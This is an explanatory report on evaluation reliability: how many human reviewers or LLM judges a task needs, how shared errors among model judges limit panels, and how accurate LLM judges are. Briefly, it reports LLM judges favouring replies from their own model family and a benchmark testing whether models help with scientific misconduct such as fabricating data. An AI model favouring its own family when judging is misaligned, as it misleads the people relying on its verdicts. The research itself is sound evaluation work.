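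The formula holds only if the added reviewers resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's result as an upper bound where they differ. The formula also counts anything the reviewers have in common as reliability. If they all give long essays higher marks, that preference raises the correlation between panels just as agreement about quality would.

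### How many reviewers a grant proposal needs

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually assigns about three reviewers to each application for an R01, its main research grant. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used an experiment in which 412 scientists each scored three of 48 proposals. Each proposal therefore had about 26 reviews, enough to separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers.

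For overall impact, the score that matters most for funding, three reviewers' scores had a combined reliability of 0.2. It would take twelve reviewers to reach 0.5, which Forscher and colleagues consider a reasonable minimum. By the Spearman–Brown formula, both figures imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer, so reaching 0.8 would take 48 reviewers. For a proposal's significance, perhaps the most subjective criterion, it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5.

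Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three of them together reached a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and prestigious publications, which is easy to do consistently. If so, this score may be more reliable than the others because reviewers used a shortcut, and adding reviewers would make it steadier without making it a better measure of merit.

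These numbers probably make grant review look worse than it is. The experiment left out the discussion in which NIH reviewers resolve their differences, and all 48 proposals eventually won funding, half of them after revision, so few were really poor. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that estimates of agreement are often zero among top-quality proposals but exceed 0.6 across the full range of submissions.

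Suppose that quality and individual reviewers contribute equally to the variance in scores, so that *r* is 0.5. Among a shortlist of proposals where the variance in quality is only a quarter as large, *r* falls to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, even though the reviewers are just as good. A funder may therefore need only a few reviewers to weed out hopeless proposals but dozens to rank the good ones, where the decisions are harder. An NIH working group recommended at least four reviewers per application, and *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* concludes that the precision NIH requires of its scores takes substantially more.

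Scores with low reliability can still be useful. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores tended to have better outcomes in publications, citations and patents. This is a rare check on whether reviewers were right and not merely consistent, although citations partly reflect the opinions of the same profession.

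### How many laypeople match a fact-checker

Even professionals disagree about whether news stories are accurate, though a correct answer usually exists. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three professional fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. The average correlation between pairs of fact-checkers in how they scored the articles' accuracy was 0.62. When asked to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three gave the same answer for only 49.3% of the articles.

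The researchers also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and the opening. They averaged the ratings of small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see who had published the article, the average of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the 0.62. When they couldn't see the publisher, it took twelve people to reach a correlation not significantly below 0.62. Ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

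The benchmark is a little easy, though, because the crowd's scores were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's scores. If two fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a fourth should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, so it seems slightly less informative than one more fact-checker, but it is far cheaper.

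Crowds did best on articles where professional fact-checkers agreed with one another. Allen and colleagues had crowds of 26 sort articles into true and not true, and compared the results with the fact-checkers' most common verdict. The crowds matched that verdict on 82.6% of the articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of the others. Using only people with above-average political knowledge didn't significantly improve a crowd of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed for a crowd to agree with the fact-checkers as well as they agreed with one another.

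The Spearman–Brown formula puts the different tasks on one scale:

| What people scored | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of three | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of grant proposals | 0.08 | 0.20 | 48 |
| Worked example | 0.30 | 0.56 | 10 |
| Fluency in a second language | 0.37 | 0.64 | 7 |
| Creativity of drawings | 0.39 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Accuracy of news, by professional fact-checkers | 0.62 | 0.83 | 3 |

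### More texts or more opinions on each

Someone who can pay for 1,000 ratings and wants to estimate the average quality of a large collection will get a more precise estimate by having 1,000 texts rated once than by having 100 texts rated ten times. With *N* texts, *K* ratings of each, and single scores that have a variance of 1, the variance of the estimated average is (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*K*) / *N*. At *r* = 0.3, rating 1,000 texts once gives a variance of 0.001, while rating 100 texts ten times gives 0.0037, which makes the margin of error nearly twice as wide. Repeated ratings are worthwhile only for someone who needs to know about the individual texts.

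In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for people who compare two AI models. They took five sets of human ratings, on questions such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is safe, and simulated how well different budgets would distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. When they scored the models against the majority's verdict, the smallest sufficient budget used one or two ratings per text for four of the five sets. The fifth needed 100 because opinion was spread across twelve possible answers. When they scored the models against the full spread of opinion, the best number was between 40 and 240 ratings per text, but 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough.

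Most AI developers collect between one and five ratings per text. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, argue that this practice often covers too few texts to show the overall picture and gathers too few opinions on each to capture nuance. To capture nuance, they recommend more than ten opinions per text. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, reached a similar figure by training models on sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people. With about ten opinions per pair, the models learned most of what they could about how opinion divides, but they needed 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people dispute most.

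The value of each extra opinion falls quickly. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) measured how much it helps, when predicting how one person will label the emotion in a line of dialogue, to know other people's labels. In three collections, a second extra label improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

All these calculations go wrong if the same few people do most of the rating, because a harsh rater is harsh on every text. Adding texts averages out a rater's one-off errors, but only adding raters averages out habits such as harshness. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations with each rater's habits carried over from text to text. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart by accuracy rose from 500 to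 2,500.

### When one expert should decide

In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), the machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" over quality. For instance, a psychologist would judge a mental-health chatbot, and a lawyer would judge a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can listen to colleagues but makes the final decision, so nobody has to reconcile conflicting verdicts. Husain adds that if a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one conversation, its product may be too broad.

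The arithmetic of voting partly supports this advice. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, so the company would do better to let the expert decide alone. For the vote to beat the expert, the colleagues would each have to be right more than 75% of the time. Where the company is free to choose its own standard, as with the tone of a customer-service chatbot, there may be no correct answer for a vote to find.

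When only one person reviews the answers, a consistent error goes unnoticed. If the lawyer believes tenants must give 30 days' notice when the law requires 60, the lawyer will approve every answer that gives 30 and reject every answer that gives 60. A second reading will produce the same verdicts, so no disagreement will reveal the mistake. If the company uses those verdicts as its reference labels, an LLM judge that repeats the mistake will get full marks. Allen and colleagues also warn against relying on a single fact-checker, though their reason is that fact-checkers so often disagree with one another.

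A cheap safeguard is to have a second expert judge a sample of the texts without seeing the first expert's verdicts. If the two would disagree about 10% of all texts, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one disagreement. When the experts disagree, the company doesn't yet know who is right, but it knows to look up the notice period.

One expert is therefore a good choice when the organisation sets the standard and can easily change it, as with house style or how much detail an answer should contain. Several reviewers are worth using when the organisation doesn't set the standard, as with the truth of a news story, the merit of a grant proposal or whether a joke will offend readers in six countries. Husain also makes an exception for companies that work across cultures. Many products involve both kinds of decision. For example, one lawyer can decide how cautious a legal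 chatbot should sound, but a second should check the first's understanding of the law.

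## Why reviewers who share mistakes count for less

Most calculations of how much additional reviewers help assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. In practice, reviewers often misjudge the same texts, either because those texts are hard or because the reviewers learned the same wrong thing. A second reviewer who misses exactly what the first missed catches no additional problems.

### Measuring the overlap

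Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 bad texts and each misses 200. If their misses were independent, they would both miss 20% of those 200, or 40 texts. Suppose instead that they both miss 104.

| | Second reviewer misses | Second reviewer catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer misses | 104 | 96 | 200 |
| First reviewer catches | 96 | 704 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

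If one objection is enough to reject a text, this pair lets through 10.4% of the bad texts instead of 4%.

The *error correlation*, written φ, puts this overlap on a scale where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. For two reviewers with the same miss rate *m*:

- φ = (share that both miss − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Here φ is (0.104 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.4.

For larger panels there is a formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965. Pollsters need it because people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a hundred neighbours tell a pollster less than a hundred strangers. If *k* reviewers have an average error correlation of φ between pairs, the *effective number of reviewers* is

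- *n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *k* independent verdicts divides the variance by *k*. If the errors have correlation φ, the variance of the average is (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k* times a single reviewer's variance, and *n*_eff is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance. As *k* grows, *n*_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/φ.

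| Error correlation | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The Spearman–Brown formula has the same denominator, but a high correlation was good there because it came from reviewers agreeing about quality, whereas here it comes from reviewers making the same mistakes.

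The effective number measures only how steady a panel's average is. Nine reviewers who decide by flipping coins make independent mistakes, so they count as nine full reviewers under this formula.

### Faults that nobody sees

If every available reviewer misses the same 5% of bad texts, adding reviewers can't bring the miss rate below 5%. In general, if all reviewers miss the same share *d* of bad texts and each independently misses a share *q* of the rest, *n* reviewers together miss a share *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*ⁿ.

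You can't tell from the error correlation alone whether there is such a floor. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) gives a formula for a gentler case, in which texts range smoothly from easy to hard and none is certain to deceive every reviewer. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss a bad text is then the product of (*mc* + *j*) / (*c* + *j*) for *j* from 0 to *n* − 1, where *c* = 1/φ − 1. The table compares the two cases for reviewers with a 20% miss rate, with φ = 0.21 in both correlated columns.

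| Reviewers | Independent misses | 5% of bad texts deceive everyone | Difficulty varies smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

Results from two reviewers aren't enough to tell these cases apart. To find the floor, an organisation has to give the same known-bad texts to several reviewers and count how many texts they all miss.

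Liu did something similar with four language models from different companies, although the models solved problems rather than judged texts. All four gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of the questions in a mathematics collection, 3.0% in a graduate science test and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The last figure is high partly because models choosing from a fixed list will sometimes pick the same wrong option.

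Some of these shared mistakes come from errors in the exam. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions among more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them every model chose the same wrong answer, and on six more all but one did. Such agreement can mean the official answer is wrong, so anyone who measures a floor should reread the texts counted in it.

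Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't lower the error floor, but a different kind of check may get below it. Running code, for example, can expose a bug that every reader overlooked.

### Nine models and about two votes

The fullest measurement for LLM judges is in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026). Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 short items. In two sets (MNLI and SNLI), a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), it picks the more likely of two explanations for a small story. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli used their most common answer as the reference label.

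On MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similar judges could raise the total to at most about 2.6.

Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its models had made their mistakes independently. For each model, Kohli counted how often it confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. Kohli then simulated nine models that made mistakes independently at those rates and voted.

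| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges, of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Panel's accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge's accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel barely matched its best member on MNLI and did clearly worse than that member on the other two sets. For six of the nine judges, dropping that judge alone raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI.

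All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). If their votes had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent judges. Items without a clear answer may still explain many of the mistakes they share. A judge that sides with 45% of people against 49% counts as mistaken, and good judges might well do that together. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third on which people disagreed most, and only 5 from the third on which they disagreed least. That puts the error floor at about 1.5% for fairly clear items, compared with 5.1% for the whole set.

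Kohli tried the obvious remedies:

- **Different instructions.** Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the models' replies left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17.
- **Chain of thought.** When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Kohli thinks that shared reasoning amplified the shared errors.
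- **More varied families.** Two models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all crossed company lines, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93.
- **Weighted votes.** Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979 that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it by 1.3 points there but raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap to the independent prediction on any dataset.

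### Whether people are more independent

Kohli reports that human panels do better, with effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 on the three sets, but these panels were simulated. The dataset gives only the total count of each label per item, so Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's hundred. Each simulated annotator therefore combines labels from different people across items.

If one person always misreads a certain kind of sentence, the simulation spreads those errors across all ten annotators. It may estimate fairly well how ten strangers would perform, since it captures how often people get a typical item wrong. But organisations usually rely on colleagues, and the simulation can't show how often ten colleagues with the same training would err together.

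A person's random slips also raise the effective number, as the coin-flippers' do. At the settings Kohli used, a model makes few random slips, so most of its errors are systematic. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from random slips, which average out across a panel but don't make any one person a better reviewer.

The figures in the abstract-screening trial by Gartlehner and colleagues imply an error correlation of about 0.06, with a wide margin of error, for relevant studies that human readers missed, and about 0.36 for irrelevant abstracts that they kept. The second figure is close to the error correlation for Kohli's models. A plausible reason for the difference is that an irrelevant abstract that looks relevant will mislead most readers, while readers more often miss a relevant study through a lapse of attention.

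### Better models share more of their mistakes

Kohli's nine models aren't unusual. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, all answering multiple-choice questions, plus 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the larger one, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

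Models from the same company shared more errors. So did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models one would most want on a panel are therefore the most likely to repeat each other's errors.

The overlap also distorts grading. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, weaker models scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

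Newer models show the same pattern more strongly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The table gives the results on 400 pairs. The five "open-weight" models, meaning ones that anybody can download, are small.

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority's accuracy |
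|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel has by far the most effective votes, but on the first task it lost to three strong judges that mostly make the same mistakes. On a second dataset, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. An organisation therefore can't rely on the effective number of votes alone to choose the better panel.

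Hossain and colleagues don't identify why the strongest judges' errors overlap so much. Mistaken reference labels may contribute. When judges are marked wrong on only 8% of pairs, a few bad labels make up a large part of their apparent errors, and every judge that answers a mislabeled pair correctly is marked wrong on it.

Shared mistakes also mislead people who use panels to compare two AI systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of replies produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of the samples they drew, a test that counted every vote separately showed a significant difference when a test that counted each pair once did not.

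Using more models doesn't help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated Kohli's measurement on the same three datasets with 32 newer models from ten companies and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The panel's split of votes matched the split among the hundred people about as closely as the votes of two to four randomly chosen people would.

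### The case for panels

The use of LLM panels owes much to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which reported a much more favorable result. It had three small models of the time (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) judge whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and compared their majority verdict with that of GPT-4, then the usual judge. The figures are kappas measuring agreement with human verdicts.

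| Question set | Panel of three | Best member | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.627 |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.841 |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.830 |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli explains the apparent conflict by saying that Verga and colleagues compared the panel with the average judge. This is slightly imprecise, because the panel also narrowly beat its best member on two of the three sets. The two results are still compatible. A panel usually beats its average member because it cancels out some individual quirks, but whether it beats its best member depends on how much the members' mistakes overlap and how much the members differ in accuracy.

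A panel's majority vote is rarely more accurate than its strongest member. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) formed every possible panel of three from 30 models answering exam questions, and the majority beat the strongest member in only 10% of those panels. The figure rose to 19% when the strongest member was picked using a separate set of questions.

But someone without reference labels doesn't know which judge is best. In 2024 most people would have picked GPT-4, which was the weakest of the four judges on all but one of these question sets and barely better than the weakest on the other.

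Using a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of choosing a bad judge. With a few hundred reliable labels, you can find the best judge and check whether the panel is more accurate than that judge alone.

A panel of judges from different model families also dilutes favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four open-weight families all preferred replies from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the panel's membership altered 18.5% of the outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families.

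A panel can also reject a text if any reviewer objects. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) applied this rule with up to six models judging 492 AI-written database queries. If three judges each passed 60% of the wrong queries and made their mistakes independently, together they would pass 22%. The best pairs and trios accepted nearly all the correct queries but still passed up to about 60% of the wrong ones. Panels of four or five passed far fewer wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

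### What cleverer vote-counting can recover

If two of three judges are near-copies of each other, they win every majority vote, and the third judge might as well stay at home. A better rule would treat the copies as little more than one vote. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build such a rule from the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Write *J*ⱼ = 1 if judge *j* rejects the text and 0 otherwise. The log-odds that the text is bad are then

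- *b*₀ + Σ *a*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *b*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ

where the first sum runs over judges and the second over pairs. If judges echo each other equally on good and bad texts, the pair terms vanish and the model allows for the echo by adjusting each judge's weight. If they echo each other more on one kind of text, the pair terms remain, and the agreement itself becomes evidence. In an extreme case, each judge's own votes look like coin flips, yet the judges vote alike on bad texts and not on good ones. A majority vote learns nothing there, while the Ising model can identify nearly every bad text if there are enough judges.

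The method estimates its weights from the votes, without reference labels. With six judges, it was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80% for a plain majority. The figures were 79% and 69% on toxic comments, and 68% and 60% on summaries. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't compare it with the best single judge, which Kohli's panels failed to beat. Hossain and colleagues tried other ways of allowing for shared errors and found none that consistently beat a plain majority.

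*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses the different problem of a judge that breaks down. A judge may refuse to answer, or reply in a form that the software can't read and so records as zero. Unreadable replies affected 0.6% of scores on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where they affected a third of the smallest judge's scores. If three judges score a text 4, 4 and 0, the average is 2.7, but the median is 4. When judges score several qualities at once, each judge's scores form a point in space, and the method takes the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

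Taking the median score protects a panel as long as fewer than half its judges fail, so a panel of three can tolerate one failure. It doesn't protect against a mistake that two of the three share, because the median then reflects that mistake. When the judges make only small random errors, the mean is the better choice.

No method of counting votes can correct a mistake that every judge makes. If every judge accepts a bad text, its votes are the same as those for a good text that every judge accepts, so any rule based only on the votes must treat the two texts alike.

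### Repeating a model, mixing families or adding a person

Asking the same model repeatedly averages out its random errors but not its consistent ones. Suppose a model accepts a particular bad text nine times out of ten. A majority vote over 15 runs will accept that text almost every time. Rejecting a text if any of the 15 runs objects would catch the bad one about four times in five, but if the model also objects at random to good texts on 5% of its runs, this rule would reject more than half of them.

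Several different models do better than one model run repeatedly, at least at solving problems. Liu had one model write twelve solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems. Its most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, while the consensus of four different models was right 72.6% of the time. In another of Liu's comparisons, four different models beat 32 attempts by a single one. The advantage probably shrinks when the models only accept or reject a text, because all the models that misjudge it give the same wrong verdict. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even when most answers are wrong.

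Mixing model families is therefore worth trying, mainly to avoid favouritism, but judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. At Kohli's error correlation, three judges are worth 1.7 independent ones and nine are worth 2.2, so the first few judges provide most of the benefit. Which judges are on the panel matters more than how many there are. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with weaker judges whose mistakes differed. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, although they chose the replacements using the same items they tested the panel on.

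Pairing a model with a person looks more promising, because a person may notice things that models trained on similar data all overlook. But some faults are hard for everyone, and Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels are more independent. An organisation can test this by giving a person and a model the same 200 bad texts, without letting the person see the model's verdicts. When each misses 40, they should miss about 8 of the same texts if their mistakes are independent, and about 21 if their mistakes overlap as much as those of the two reviewers in the first table.

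## How an LLM judge works and how often it is right

What an LLM judge can catch depends partly on the model and partly on what it has in front of it.

### One judgement, step by step

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, tested how faithfully Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reports the content of the YouTube videos it cites. They collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video, and gave every claim to three LLM judges.

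The instructions defined seven possible verdicts. A claim was "supported" if it was a valid summary of the evidence. Otherwise the judge had to name the kind of failure, such as contradicting the evidence, overstating it or adding details missing from it. The judge also received the sentences around the claim, to work out what words like "it" referred to, but was told not to treat them as evidence. The evidence was the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

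Some judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. A language model generates each piece of text based on what came before, so the reasons can change the verdict only if they come first. Writing reasons doesn't always help, and it made Kohli's panel of nine models slightly less accurate.

The judge gives its verdict as text, which software then has to turn into something countable. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello merged the six kinds of failure into one category, "unsupported". Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, asked for a score from 0 to 100, with a description of each 20-point band, and averaged three runs. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, had models answer each criterion for selecting a study separately, then combined the answers into a decision with a formula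 such as "A and B, and not C". This worked slightly worse than asking the model for an overall decision, but it lets a person see which criterion a study failed.

The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word can give a finer score than the one it writes. Suppose a judge gives the score 4 a probability of 60%, the score 3 a probability of 30% and the score 5 a probability of 10%. The written score will usually be 4, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8. Averages like this can separate two texts that would both get a 4. However, Norman, Rivera and Hughes found in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that most of the companies whose models they tested don't reveal these probabilities.

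### One text, two texts or a text and its source

A judge that scores one text on its own needs a fixed standard, and models differ widely in the standard they apply. In the YouTube audit, the share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on how strict the judge was.

Asking the judge which of two texts is better avoids part of this problem, because a harsh judge is harsh on both. The comparison suits someone choosing between two AI systems, but it is little use to an editor deciding whether a single manuscript is good enough, since the better of two texts may still be bad.

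The judge can also check a text against a source, and some faults can't be found any other way. Suppose a physiotherapist says in a video that most people with a frozen shoulder improve within a few months, and a search system cites the video and writes that "78% of patients improve within 12 weeks". A judge with the transcript can find that neither number is in it. Without the transcript, the judge can't tell whether the physiotherapist gave those figures, because the sentence is fluent and plausible either way. A more capable model has the same problem unless it can look up the video or happens to have learned its contents in training.

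Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello found that this kind of failure was common. Outright contradictions were rarer than exaggerations and precise details with no basis in the video. They note that an exact percentage may even make a claim sound more authoritative.

The source also has to be complete. Their judges read only text, so a figure shown on a slide but never said aloud would have looked invented.

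### Narrow questions

LLM judges come closest to matching people when the question is narrow. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, asked 16 language models for help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each reply complied or refused. Three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 replies. The judges' agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 and 0.868, while agreement between pairs of people ranged from 0.852 to 0.894. The consensus was slightly easier to match than one person's labels, but either judge would make a reasonable fourth annotator. Claude completed only 95.5% of its judgements, against 99.5% for GPT-5.5, so anyone using an LLM judge also needs a way to handle the texts it fails to judge.

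Checking claims against the videos is a little harder. Two people labelled separate samples of about 100 claims, and the judges agreed with them on between 80.4% and 95.0% of the claims. The two people agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled.

One of the two samples contained 46 unsupported claims and 55 supported ones. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the unsupported claims, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok 4.1 Fast missed seven. Each judge rejected three to five of the supported claims. Compared with the other person's judgements, GPT-5.2 did worse, mainly because it rejected 12 claims that this person had accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter standard for what counts as an exaggeration, which is partly a matter of judgement.

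Gemini's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample had equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected, so it included only about 50 accepted ones. If 2% of all the claims Gemini accepts were unsupported, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them 36% of the time. At that rate, if Gemini accepted 950 of 1,000 claims, and 45 of the 50 it rejected were unsupported, it would miss 19 of the 64 unsupported claims, or 30%.

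Judges have improved quickly at recognising correct answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models on several collections of paired answers. The labels in JudgeBench mark the objectively correct answer, for instance to a mathematics or coding problem, while those in MT-Bench mark the answer experts preferred. The table gives the share of pairs on which some of the judges agreed with the labels, excluding ties.

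| Judge | Released | Correct answer (JudgeBench) | Preferred answer (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-4o was a poor judge of correctness, given that guessing would be right half the time, while the best models of early 2026 were rarely wrong. Models became almost no better in two years at judging which answer experts prefer, probably because experts disagree with one another and no judge can agree with all of them.

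Gemini's 84.9% agreement with people on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, but chance explains only part of this one. If the three labels (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the percentages exclude and the kappas seem to include. If so, LLM judges often pick a winner when people call a tie.

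### Broad ratings

A chatbot could advise Rwandan community health workers on their patients, but someone has to check its answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had six Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges rate answers to health workers' questions. Some answers came from AI models and others from local clinicians. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, including logical reasoning, possible harm and understanding of the local context. Two clinicians scored each answer and then discussed any scores more than one point apart.

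The judges received the full list of criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. They returned eleven scores and a short justification. Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, met this standard on four of the eleven criteria. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight. Claude was the most expensive judge at about 12 cents per answer, but a clinician cost $9.17, or 75 times as much.

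The four-out-of-eleven result measures how lenient the judges were on average, so it is a poor guide to whether they would catch a particular bad answer. A judge that gave every answer the clinicians' average score would pass on all eleven criteria, even though its scores wouldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. If a judge was always half a point too harsh, it would fail on all eleven, although adding half a point to each score would fix it.

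Agreement on individual answers is more informative. The average kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Judges therefore agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with each other, though the clinicians' discussions must have raised the agreement between them.

Clinicians found that some answers were biased against certain groups of people, but virtually every judge gave every answer a perfect score on this criterion. A half-point correction can't fix this, because the scores don't distinguish biased answers from unbiased ones. Some judges' scores were also further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, especially those of MedGemma, a medical model, and GPT-5.

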